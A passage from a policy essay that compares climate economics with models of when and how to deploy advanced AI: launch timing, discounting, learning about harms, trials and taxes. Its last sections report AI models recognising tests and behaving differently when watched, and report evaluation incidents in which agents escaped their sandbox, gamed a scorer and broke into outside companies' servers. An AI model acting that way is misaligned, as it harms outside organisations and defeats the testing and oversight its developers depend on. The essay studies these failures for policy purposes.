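Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes eight months starting from 20%, and about nine years starting from 50%. If research removes half the risk each year, the best wait starting from 50% is about four years. But if it removes only 1% a year, in the model it is best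 to launch at once even with a 50% risk, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small reduction in risk.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects a burst of progress once a finished system exists, because researchers can test it and use it to help with their work. Progress slows later as they run out of easy problems. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

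Like the rising carbon price in DICE, this plan is lenient first and strict later. Most of the effort in DICE comes later because abatement gets cheaper and the harm per tonne grows, whereas Bostrom puts the pause late because researchers learn more in a year when they have the system to study. A mistake in timing is also much more serious under his plan. A government that raises its carbon price five years late gets somewhat more warming, while a developer that means to pause just before deployment and then fails to do so takes the full risk.

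A pause can also go on too long. Bostrom suggests that people who resolve to launch on a certain date may hesitate when it comes and find a reason to put it off. Even if nobody's preferences change, those in charge may always be healthy enough to favour a few more decades of delay, because new people with the same preferences will have replaced them by the time those decades have passed. A temporary restriction would then become a permanent refusal, which forgoes much more of the benefit.

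### Whose lives and which preferences

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Haggstrom's main complaints in *Full speed ahead!* are this restriction and that Bostrom considers people's welfare but mostly ignores what they want. Many people care whether humanity continues and would not accept a large risk of its extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Haggstrom also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, an issue Bostrom does not address.

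Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a sound view, and that working out its implications separately is normal philosophy. He adds that governments in practice care far more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. His paper also addresses preferences about others, saying that old people who want more time for their grandchildren are roughly balanced by young people who want their grandparents to live. This answers the point about family but not the one about humanity, because his calculation includes no group whose welfare would offset that of people not yet born.

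Leaving them out changes the answer greatly. The table starts with a 20% risk, which research reduces by a tenth each year, and changes one assumption in Bostrom's formula at a time.

| Assumption | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case | 19% | 8 months |
| A year of life next year counts 3% less than one now | 15% | 2.6 years |
| AI raises remaining life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400 | 6% | 11 years |
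| Only humanity's survival counts | 0.4% | 38 years |

The last row replaces the yearly death rate of 2.5% with the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause, about 0.04% a year based on expert estimates in the forecasting tournament. It assumes that a successful AI would remove that risk completely. Humanity does not face the deadline of a few decades that individuals do, so it can wait until AI is much safer.

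The third row shows how much depends on the assumed medical breakthrough. If the gain is only 20 years, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model falls from 97% to 33%. Bostrom also accepts that ordinary medicine or less powerful AI might greatly slow ageing. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face no more risk of dying than they now face in ten years. He thinks a quick breakthrough is unlikely because new treatments need long trials. But the possibility means that a policy that holds back superintelligence and leaves medical AI alone gives up less than one that stops both, much as clean power lowers the cost of giving up coal.

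The best launch date varies even among people alive today. In the basic case, a person with ten years left should accept a launch with a 48% risk, while a person with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom takes this as a reason to launch somewhat sooner if policy gives priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick. His model also does not specify who gets the treatment. He notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the formula would justify killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests that life expectancy alone is a poor measure of what a launch is worth.

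### Discounting over years and over generations

Much of the disagreement in climate economics about how fast to act comes from the discount rate. The usual formula is ρ + γg, where ρ is how much less people care about the future simply because it is later, γ is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for γ and 1.3% for g, which gives 1.4% a year. Nordhaus preferred values that give about 5.5%. A loss of $100 a century from now is worth $25 today at Stern's rate and about 50 cents at Nordhaus's. This is a large part of why Stern wanted drastic cuts at once and Nordhaus wanted a gradual rise in the carbon price.

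Over ten years, the same $100 is worth $87 or $59. If the danger from AI is a decade away, the two economists' valuations of it would differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 50, so discounting gives little reason to dismiss it. Discounting reduces the benefits more. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, Nordhaus's values would give a discount rate of 21.5%, because extra income is worth little to people who are already so rich. When economists apply their own discounting rule, the forgone income is therefore worth less than it appears to be in a table of growth rates.

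Discounting can have opposite effects on climate policy and AI policy. A government that discounts climate damage heavily does less to prevent it, because the costs of policy come first and the harm comes later. In Bostrom's basic model, the harm from a failed AI launch comes at once, while the benefit of a successful one is spread over centuries. A discount rate of 3% therefore shrinks the benefit more than the harm, and lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting shortens the best delay, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

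Stern thought it wrong to value people less for being born later, so he set ρ at 0.1% only to account for the chance each year that humanity dies out. Climate models can treat this chance as fixed because a carbon tax hardly affects it, but changing it is the main purpose of AI policy. An economic model of AI that includes extinction risk only as part of a fixed discount rate therefore leaves out most of what people disagree about.

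Giving more weight to future generations usually favours caution, because extinction would prevent them from existing. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer and the world would hold more people. That result again depends on comparing building AI now with never building it. If people delay AI by ten years, later generations still get nearly all of those longer lives, so concern for them gives little reason to hurry.

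## Models of how society learns about harm, and the policies they favour

The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it. In most climate models, knowledge improves with time and research, whatever the level of emissions. That is a reasonable simplification, because emitting more is a poor way to learn about warming. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by 0.45 °C, so a year of emissions at today's rate adds about 0.02 °C. Doubling emissions for a year as an experiment would add another 0.02 °C. Nobody could detect that effect, because the world's temperature often changes naturally by 0.1 °C or more from one year to the next. The extra gas would also stay in the air after the experiment ended.

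People do learn from use in the climate case, but mostly about the remedy. Manufacturers learned to make cheap solar panels by making many of them, which is a reason to start climate policy early. With AI, people may have to use the technology to discover its harms, which is a reason to start using it early. Economists who model AI disagree about how much learning about harms depends on use. Some assume that people learn through time, research or testing, however little anyone deploys the technology (learning without use). Others assume that people learn only by deploying it, and learn faster the more they deploy (learning from use).

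### Waiting for news that comes by itself

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society can learn whether a new technology is harmful without using it. Their model economy has many sectors, such as education, banking and the media. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. From then on, it does damage every year in each sector that uses it. Some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology, but the rest are stuck with the new one permanently.

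A sector should switch to the new technology when

N − O > p × [O ÷ (r − g_O) + (D − N) ÷ (r − g_N)]

O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, r is the discount rate, and p is the chance that a disaster arrives in the coming year and leaves the sector stuck. The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss, which includes all the output a stuck sector would have produced with the old technology and all later damage beyond the new technology's output.

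In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is 1%. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't switch back, which makes p 0.5%. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology improves by 2% a year, so a sector that produces 100 a year with the old technology has future output worth 100 ÷ (0.04 − 0.02), or 5,000.

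In a sector where the damage after a disaster would exactly cancel the new technology's output, switching carries a 0.5% probability of losing the 5,000, an expected loss of 25. The sector should switch at once only if the new technology would raise its output from 100 to more than 125. In a sector where the damage would be five times output, no improvement is large enough to justify switching at first, because the expected damage grows in proportion to output.

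The sector's prospects improve as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster is coming, there is a 37% chance that it won't have happened within 20 years. After 20 quiet years, people should therefore lower their estimate of the probability that one is coming from 20% to about 8%. More sectors then pass the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

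### Why faster progress calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, if the possible damage is large. In their model, a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, just as better language models produce more convincing disinformation. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress also increases the technology's future benefits, but a sector that waits a few years still receives nearly all of them.

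The table follows from their equations, with damage in different sectors ranging from one to five times output. The two technologies start out equally good.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | Sectors using the technology if it adds 0.6 points to yearly growth | Sectors using it if it adds 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
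| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's summary, full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Adoption starts about nine years earlier in the faster case, because the technology is soon clearly better than the old one, but it then falls behind adoption in the slower case.

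The result holds only if the damage is large. The abstract of the working paper (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) omits this condition, but the published version includes it. If a sector would still benefit overall from using the technology after a disaster, faster progress is a reason to adopt it sooner. Some delay is still worthwhile in that case, and any chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.

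The conclusion that faster progress calls for slower adoption also depends on the damage being permanent. A sector that cannot switch back suffers damage forever, and the damage grows as the technology improves. If stuck sectors instead became able to switch back at a rate of 5% a year, they would be stuck for 20 years on average. With every other number unchanged, full adoption would then take about 24 years in the slower case and 15 years in the faster one, so faster progress would be a reason to adopt sooner. The assumption of permanent damage may be wrong for the harms that Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind, such as disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks.

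### What forty years means

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that most of the numbers behind them are unknown. For the chance of a disaster, they took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubled it to 20% to allow for lesser harms. But the disaster in their model is damage of one to five times output in the sectors that adopted the technology, rather than extinction, and nobody has run a survey on how likely that is. Starting from 10% instead of 20% would bring full adoption forward by 11 to 13 years.

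The model also cannot cover the growth rates that make AI most exciting, such as the 10% in Jones's case, because the new technology's benefits add up to infinity unless it improves more slowly than the 4% discount rate. People in the model are risk-neutral and measure damage in units of output, which may not suit a threat to human survival.

The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it, so it probably understates what society loses by waiting. AI companies pay for research partly with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. If slow adoption also slowed research, society would lose some of the later benefits that it keeps in the model.

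Above all, people in the model learn as much about the technology's dangers when nobody uses it as when everybody does, so a year without signs of harm is equally reassuring in both cases. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. They leave to later work the possibility that early use teaches people about the dangers, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

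### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that society learns whether AI is harmful only by using it. In his two-period model, society chooses how much to use AI now and then chooses again. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices during the first period equals the share of possible use that takes place, rising from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

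Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 20% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. On average, full use is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per period, so society would use AI fully even if it could never learn more. The best choice in the first period depends on how people learn and whether they can withdraw AI in the second.

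| How people find out | Best early use if they can withdraw AI | Total value | Best early use if they can't | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 100% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Only from use | 100% | 0.92 | 69% | 0.43 |
| A laboratory reveals half of real harms, and use reveals nothing | 100% | 0.65 | 0% | 0.45 |

If society can withdraw AI, using it fully at once is clearly best, since this brings both the early benefit and certain knowledge. If it can't, early use has two opposing effects. More use makes it likelier that people discover the harm, but leaves less of the economy in which they can still avoid it. With a share x in use, the value of learning is proportional to

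x × (1 − x)

This is zero when x is 0, because nobody learns anything, and zero when x is 1, because nobody can act on what they learn. It is highest when x is 50%, but the average benefit of 0.2 is a reason to go somewhat higher, and the best share is 69%.

When a laboratory can test for harms, society no longer needs to use AI to learn about them. If the laboratory reveals half of all real harms, each unit of early use brings an average benefit of 0.20 and an expected loss of 0.27 from being stuck with a harm that the laboratory later discovers, so society should wait. If it revealed less than 37%, the expected loss would be smaller than the benefit, and full use would be best again. In this model, a weak testing programme is therefore no reason for delay, even when adoption is irreversible.

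These results follow from the payoffs in the January draft of Gans (2024). One formula in that draft gives 94% instead of 69%, but it does not match the draft's payoffs.

The chance to learn from use can justify adopting AI even when its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit. This is the case when the chance of harm is above 25%, and a society that could learn nothing would then avoid AI. A society that can withdraw AI later should still use it fully if the chance is below 39%, because learning whether to continue is worth risking one bad period. (A sign error in the draft raises this threshold to 61%.) If society can't withdraw AI, early use is justified only up to a chance of about 29%, and between 25% and that limit it should be held to 40 to 50% of what is possible.

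The table also shows the value of being able to withdraw AI. When people learn only from use, the total value is 0.92 if they can withdraw it and 0.43 if they can't. Even a perfect laboratory would raise the 0.43 only to 0.72. In a commentary adapted from a lecture, Gans (2024) argues for making AI adoption more reversible, perhaps through reforms to institutions and infrastructure. For instance, a hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI, so that they could still work if the hospital had to switch the system off.

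Spending on limiting the damage also affects how much people need to learn. If better cyber defences or support for displaced workers cut the possible damage from 4 to 3, society should use AI fully from the start, even if withdrawing it later were impossible. Unlike a delay, which helps only if the evidence arrives in time, this spending helps whenever the harm occurs.

### How much use it takes to learn

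Neither assumption fits AI as a whole. In Gans's laboratory case, people learn nothing from use, which is as extreme as assuming that they learn only from use. If a laboratory reveals half of real harms and use independently reveals more, in proportion to its extent, the best early use in the irreversible example is 37%, between the 0% and 69% in the table.

The other doubtful assumption is that people learn in proportion to use. A trial with a thousand students may tell teachers nearly as much about a chatbot's effect on exam results as a trial with a million. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this with a formula in which the chance of learning is

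(users ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

where α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test on 1% of the people needed for certainty has a 10% chance of revealing the harm. If α is 0.1, the chance is 63%. Putting this second value into Gans's irreversible example, with full use needed for certainty, lowers the best early use from 69% to about 15%. The need to learn from use is therefore an argument for trials, and it supports rapid adoption everywhere only when small trials reveal little.

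Some harms can be learned about only once AI is widely used. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples, and concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms while it lasts. A trial in one school can show whether a chatbot weakens its students' arithmetic, but not how universities and employers will change their demands once every student has one. Similarly, a firm can measure how many hours AI saves, but the effect on employment depends on what its customers and competitors do next. Gans notes that laboratory tests may therefore mislead people in either direction. A social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test may change behaviour later, while an educational tool that puts students off at first may eventually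 help them.

Learning without use suits dangers that come from what a system can do. Researchers can ask a model to find flaws in software or to guide novices through a laboratory procedure without releasing it to the public. They can also test a medical system on old scans whose diagnosis is known. Drug regulators and building inspectors already work this way. In principle, researchers can test for loss of control this way too, but the tests would be less reliable if a system behaved differently when tested.

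Gans assumes that people suffer the damage in the first period and choose better in the second, so learning from use does not help against extinction or a permanent seizure of power. His argument against delay is strongest for widespread, visible and repairable harms, such as poor teaching or unreliable customer service, and weakest for the harms that most worry supporters of a pause.

Some harms also take time to appear, however many people use the technology. A profession might not lose its skills until the last people trained without AI retire, and doubling the number of users would not bring that date forward. Because learning about these harms depends on how long people have used AI, society would learn more from a long trial in a few places than from a short one everywhere. Neither model includes such delayed harms, which favour starting early on a small scale.

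### The case for a price on carbon

Economists also disagree about which instrument a government should use when it knows too little. For carbon dioxide, most prefer a price, such as a tax on each tonne, to a fixed limit on emissions. The reasoning goes back to Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which starts from the fact that firms know more than the government about the cost of cutting pollution.

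Suppose each tonne does $100 of harm, and the government expects the cost of cutting one more tonne to rise by $10 with every million tonnes cut. The best cut is then 10 million tonnes, where the last tonne costs $100. The government can order that cut or impose a tax of $100 a tonne, and it expects the same result from both. Suppose every tonne then turns out to cost $50 more to cut than expected. Under the tax, firms stop at 5 million tonnes, which is the best cut at the true cost. Under the order, they must cut another 5 million tonnes, which costs $125 million more than the harm it avoids.

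The tax does better because the harm per tonne stays the same however much firms emit. If the harm rose steeply at some level, as in the example of the lake and its trout, a limit would be safer, because firms facing a tax could pass that level if cleaning up proved expensive. Weitzman's general formula for the expected advantage of a price over a limit is

σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here c is how steeply the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as the cut gets larger, b is how steeply the benefit of cutting one more tonne falls, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost. A price is better when c is larger than b. For a stock pollutant, b is small, since one year's emissions hardly change the harm per tonne. Newell and Pizer developed this argument in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (2003) and found that it favours a price for carbon dioxide.

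Misuse of a dangerous AI model is closer to the case of the lake. The first copies may do most of the damage, so if a government sets the tax too low and a developer pays it and releases the model, raising the tax afterwards would be too late to prevent much of the harm. A tax is more plausible for harms that grow steadily with use, such as fraud or lost practice in a skill, provided that the government can find something to tax that tracks the harm as closely as tonnes of carbon track climate damage.

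### Why a corrective tax can fail for AI

A corrective (Pigouvian) tax charges people for the harm they do to others. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that such a tax fails for AI because developers and regulators disagree about the risk, and regulators cannot observe what developers believe. In their model, a single developer can release a system to everyone, or try it on a limited group first and then expand or withdraw it. The developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society and bears only part of the harm.

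For example, suppose a system is worth $100 to each user, the regulator expects it to do $120 of harm to society per user, and the developer expects $60. If the government charges for the harm after it happens, the developer expects to earn $100 and pay $60 per user, so it releases the system to everyone. Liability after the fact works only if developers share the regulator's view of the danger. It works even less well if a company can go bankrupt before paying for a large disaster.

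The government could instead charge the $120 in advance. The developer then loses $20 on each early user, so it won't release the system widely, but it will pay for a trial in the hope of good news. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator will run too large a trial. If α is 0.5, a developer that expects twice as much gain from the trial makes it four times as large. The regulator could correct this with a further charge, but the right amount depends on the developer's private belief. If the regulator asks, developers will claim to be more worried than they are, because worried developers pay less.

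Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator limit the number of people in the trial, then decide on wider release after seeing the results. In their model, this gives the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what developers think. Every developer wants a trial at least as large as the limit, so they all run one of exactly that size.

The argument is only against an ordinary charge per user while people are still learning. After the trial, a tax works in the model, because the regulator can set it at zero for a safe system or take all the revenue from a harmful one. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a tax with sudden jumps could copy their rule by confiscating revenue from any developer that departs from the right trial size. They cite Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), which models society's choice between two competing technologies.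 They report that an unrestricted tax set in advance produces the best outcome there, but that model has no hidden differences of belief.

The more serious weakness is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. The regulator's limit protects people from overconfident developers if the regulator is right about the danger, but it makes trials too small and keeps useful systems off the market if the developers are right. The model treats the two sides' starting beliefs as fixed and offers no way to tell which is better founded. The limit still has one advantage over a ban without a trial, because a trial produces public evidence that can prove either side wrong.

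Regulators already use staged release outside AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced regulatory sandboxes in 2015, which let firms try financial products on a limited number of customers, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have followed. AI developers sometimes stage releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, under the name Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would restrain itself in this way. Their model predicts such restraint when a developer fears that it will bear enough of the harm itself, but also predicts that the developer will be less cautious than society would like.

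If a release can't be reversed, they conclude that the regulator should either allow it or forbid it, because they give the second period no weight and so learning has no value. In Gans's model, by contrast, an irreversible release to some users still leaves a decision to make about everyone else, so a trial can be worthwhile. In practice, the difference is whether a trial stays limited. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off the testers and protect everyone else, even if the testers have already suffered some harm. An open-weight model has no such stage, because releasing it to a few users may make it available to everyone, so it has to be tested before publication.

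### Different sectors, different rules

Acemoglu and Lensman think a tax can work if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. Firms in their model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax charges them for the rest:

p × (D − F) ÷ (r − g_N)

F is the part of the yearly damage that falls on the firm. Suppose the damage would be four times a sector's output and firms would bear half of it. With the earlier numbers, the tax starts at 71% of output if the new technology adds 0.6 points to growth. If it adds 1.8 points, the tax starts at five times output, which is effectively a ban.

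The tax then changes over time in the opposite way to the best carbon price, which rises by about 3% a year in DICE. Growing capabilities push it up, but each quiet year lowers the expected damage. In this example the tax starts to fall at once and eventually disappears. If the technology improved faster than people learned about it, the tax would rise instead. A government that copied the gradual tightening of climate policy would therefore have the timing backwards, if the main purpose of its policy was to wait for evidence. (This does not count against Bostrom's late pause, which is meant for studying a finished system.)

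Without a tax, adoption is still slow in their example. If firms bear all of the damage in the safest sector and slightly less than half in the most dangerous, all sectors adopt after about 30 years when the technology adds 0.6 points to growth, and after about 40 when it adds 1.8. Real adoption has been far quicker. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Either firms and users expect to bear much less of the harm than in the model, or they think a disaster is much less likely. In the first case, regulation has to close a larger gap than in the example.

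A single tax rate for all sectors slows adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. The firms that expect the least damage to themselves always go first, even if they do the most damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for social media platforms. If the most harmful uses are also the most attractive to firms, a general tax on AI delays the harmless uses too, and the harmful ones still come first.

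A government can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology by banning it until a certain date in those where it could do most damage, and allowing it in the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman also call this a regulatory sandbox, though their version doesn't limit the number of users in the sectors without a ban. They prove that some ban of this kind always improves on having no regulation, provided that firms bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a general tax is better still. A ban by sector requires less information than a separate tax for each, because the government needs to know which sectors to ban but doesn't have to estimate the cost of the damage in each one. The government still needs a basis for choosing the date, which in their model is the evidence that keeps arriving while the dangerous sectors wait. If only use in those sectors can reveal the harm,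 the ban has to allow trials there.

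## Experiments and incidents: a source of risk that responds

A trial is informative only if what is being tested behaves as it would elsewhere. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in a laboratory flask just as it does in the atmosphere. But an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently, and people who misuse AI can adapt to a new safeguard.

### Nature and opponents

The danger from an opponent, unlike the danger from nature, depends on what the decision maker knows or plans. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed terrorism with methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that using these methods for terrorism can make protection worse. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the terrorists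 learn of the ranking. They might avoid the two ranked most likely, because the defenders have prepared for those, and the two ranked least likely, because those would probably fail.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, as their main example shows. A group can attack city A or city B, and both sides put the chance of success at 30% in A and 60% in B. A successful attack on an unprotected city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 in either city.

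If the attackers know no more than the defender, they attack B. Protecting B heavily then saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting both A and B saves 480,000. But suppose the attackers can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, and attack A if it wouldn't. Protecting B heavily still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting both now saves 576,000. The defender should now protect both, even though its own information is the same. The attackers' research also raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

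In Pindyck's climate example, only the government learns during the ten-year wait. A government that waits to restrict AI also gives criminals time to learn what AI can do for them, a drawback of waiting that his model doesn't include.

Some analysts reply that experts can simply allow for what terrorists know when they estimate probabilities. Brown and Cox answer that this may be worse than useless when the attackers know things the experts don't. They illustrate the problem with invented records of past attacks:

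| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 11% |
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |

A defender who sees only the first row will strengthen the defences against A, which looks more successful only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If better defences push everyone towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often as it did with A. An AI company that blocks the kind of request behind most known misuse could make the same mistake. I find this convincing as a warning about past success rates, but not as a case against using probabilities at all, since Brown and Cox need them for their own examples. They recommend choosing the protection that does least badly across all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and building systems that recover quickly.

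An opponent's ability to respond can also help the defender, who can deter a terrorist but not a hurricane. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who doesn't know which targets the attacker values most. Protecting one place makes an attack elsewhere more likely, but the defender can use this to steer the attacker, and does better by making its defences public than by hiding them. This is an argument for announcing that an AI safeguard exists, but not for publishing how it works.

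### Models that recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked AI models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts for governments, notes that models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

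Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across varied tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may disappear outside tests, though the experiment doesn't show how much. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

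Tests can also overstate the danger when models recognize that they are being tested. After several of its models attacked real computer systems during tests, Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation. The model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better on the real internet, so the 30% could overstate the danger, whereas o3's 0.4% could understate it. Testers therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests by adding a standard margin to every result.

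### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has a hidden tendency to do serious harm, and that the available test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of harmful systems, a clean result lowers the chance of harm to

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If harmful systems often recognise the test and it catches only 30% of them, the chance after a clean result is still 15%.

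How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing the system brings a benefit of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 9 if it is harmful. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10%, so a government with no test should refuse it.

| Share of harmful systems the test catches | Chance of harm after a clean result | Average gain from waiting for the test |
|---|---|---|
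| 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 15% | 0 |
| 60% | 9% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

Waiting for the 30% test gains nothing, because the government should refuse release whatever the result. In this example, waiting for a test helps only if the test catches more than 56% of harmful systems.

Overrating a weak test can be worse than having no test. If the government thinks the test catches 90% when it catches 30%, it will release the system after a clean result and lose 0.46 on average. With no test, it would have refused to release the system and lost nothing. A weak test is still useful for a system that people would release even without a test. If the possible loss is 3 instead of 9, releasing without a test gains 0.20 on average, and releasing only after a clean result on the 30% test gains 0.38.

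Repeating the test helps only if its misses are independent. Seven independent rounds of the 30% test would lower the chance of harm to about 2%. But if the other 70% of harmful systems pass because they recognise the test, they will pass all seven rounds, and the chance will stay at 15%. More time then adds little unless researchers use it to develop a different test. In the climate case, another decade of temperature readings narrows the estimates even with the same thermometers.

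### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to score, and some found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

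OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. They could already produce the answers the test required, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them, which it did not do. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so the way people measured the agents helped to cause the harm.

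This response didn't require hostility towards people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing off-limits systems, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. METR's findings are also limited, because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records, and did not assess the company's safeguards or repairs.

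According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or ignored several earlier warnings. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, but they decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they took a compromised system offline. They closed the routes they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route.

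Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found the link to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and eight weeks after agents first got onto the internet without permission.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, rebuilt the affected systems and stopped all use of the main model. It also tightened its network controls and began extending automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to all work in which they use tools. It says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, running the agents with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. This suggests that the incident is poor evidence of how the agents behave in ordinary use, but OpenAI designed and ran the experiments itself, after the incident.

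### What other developers found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left a connection open. In one case, a model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

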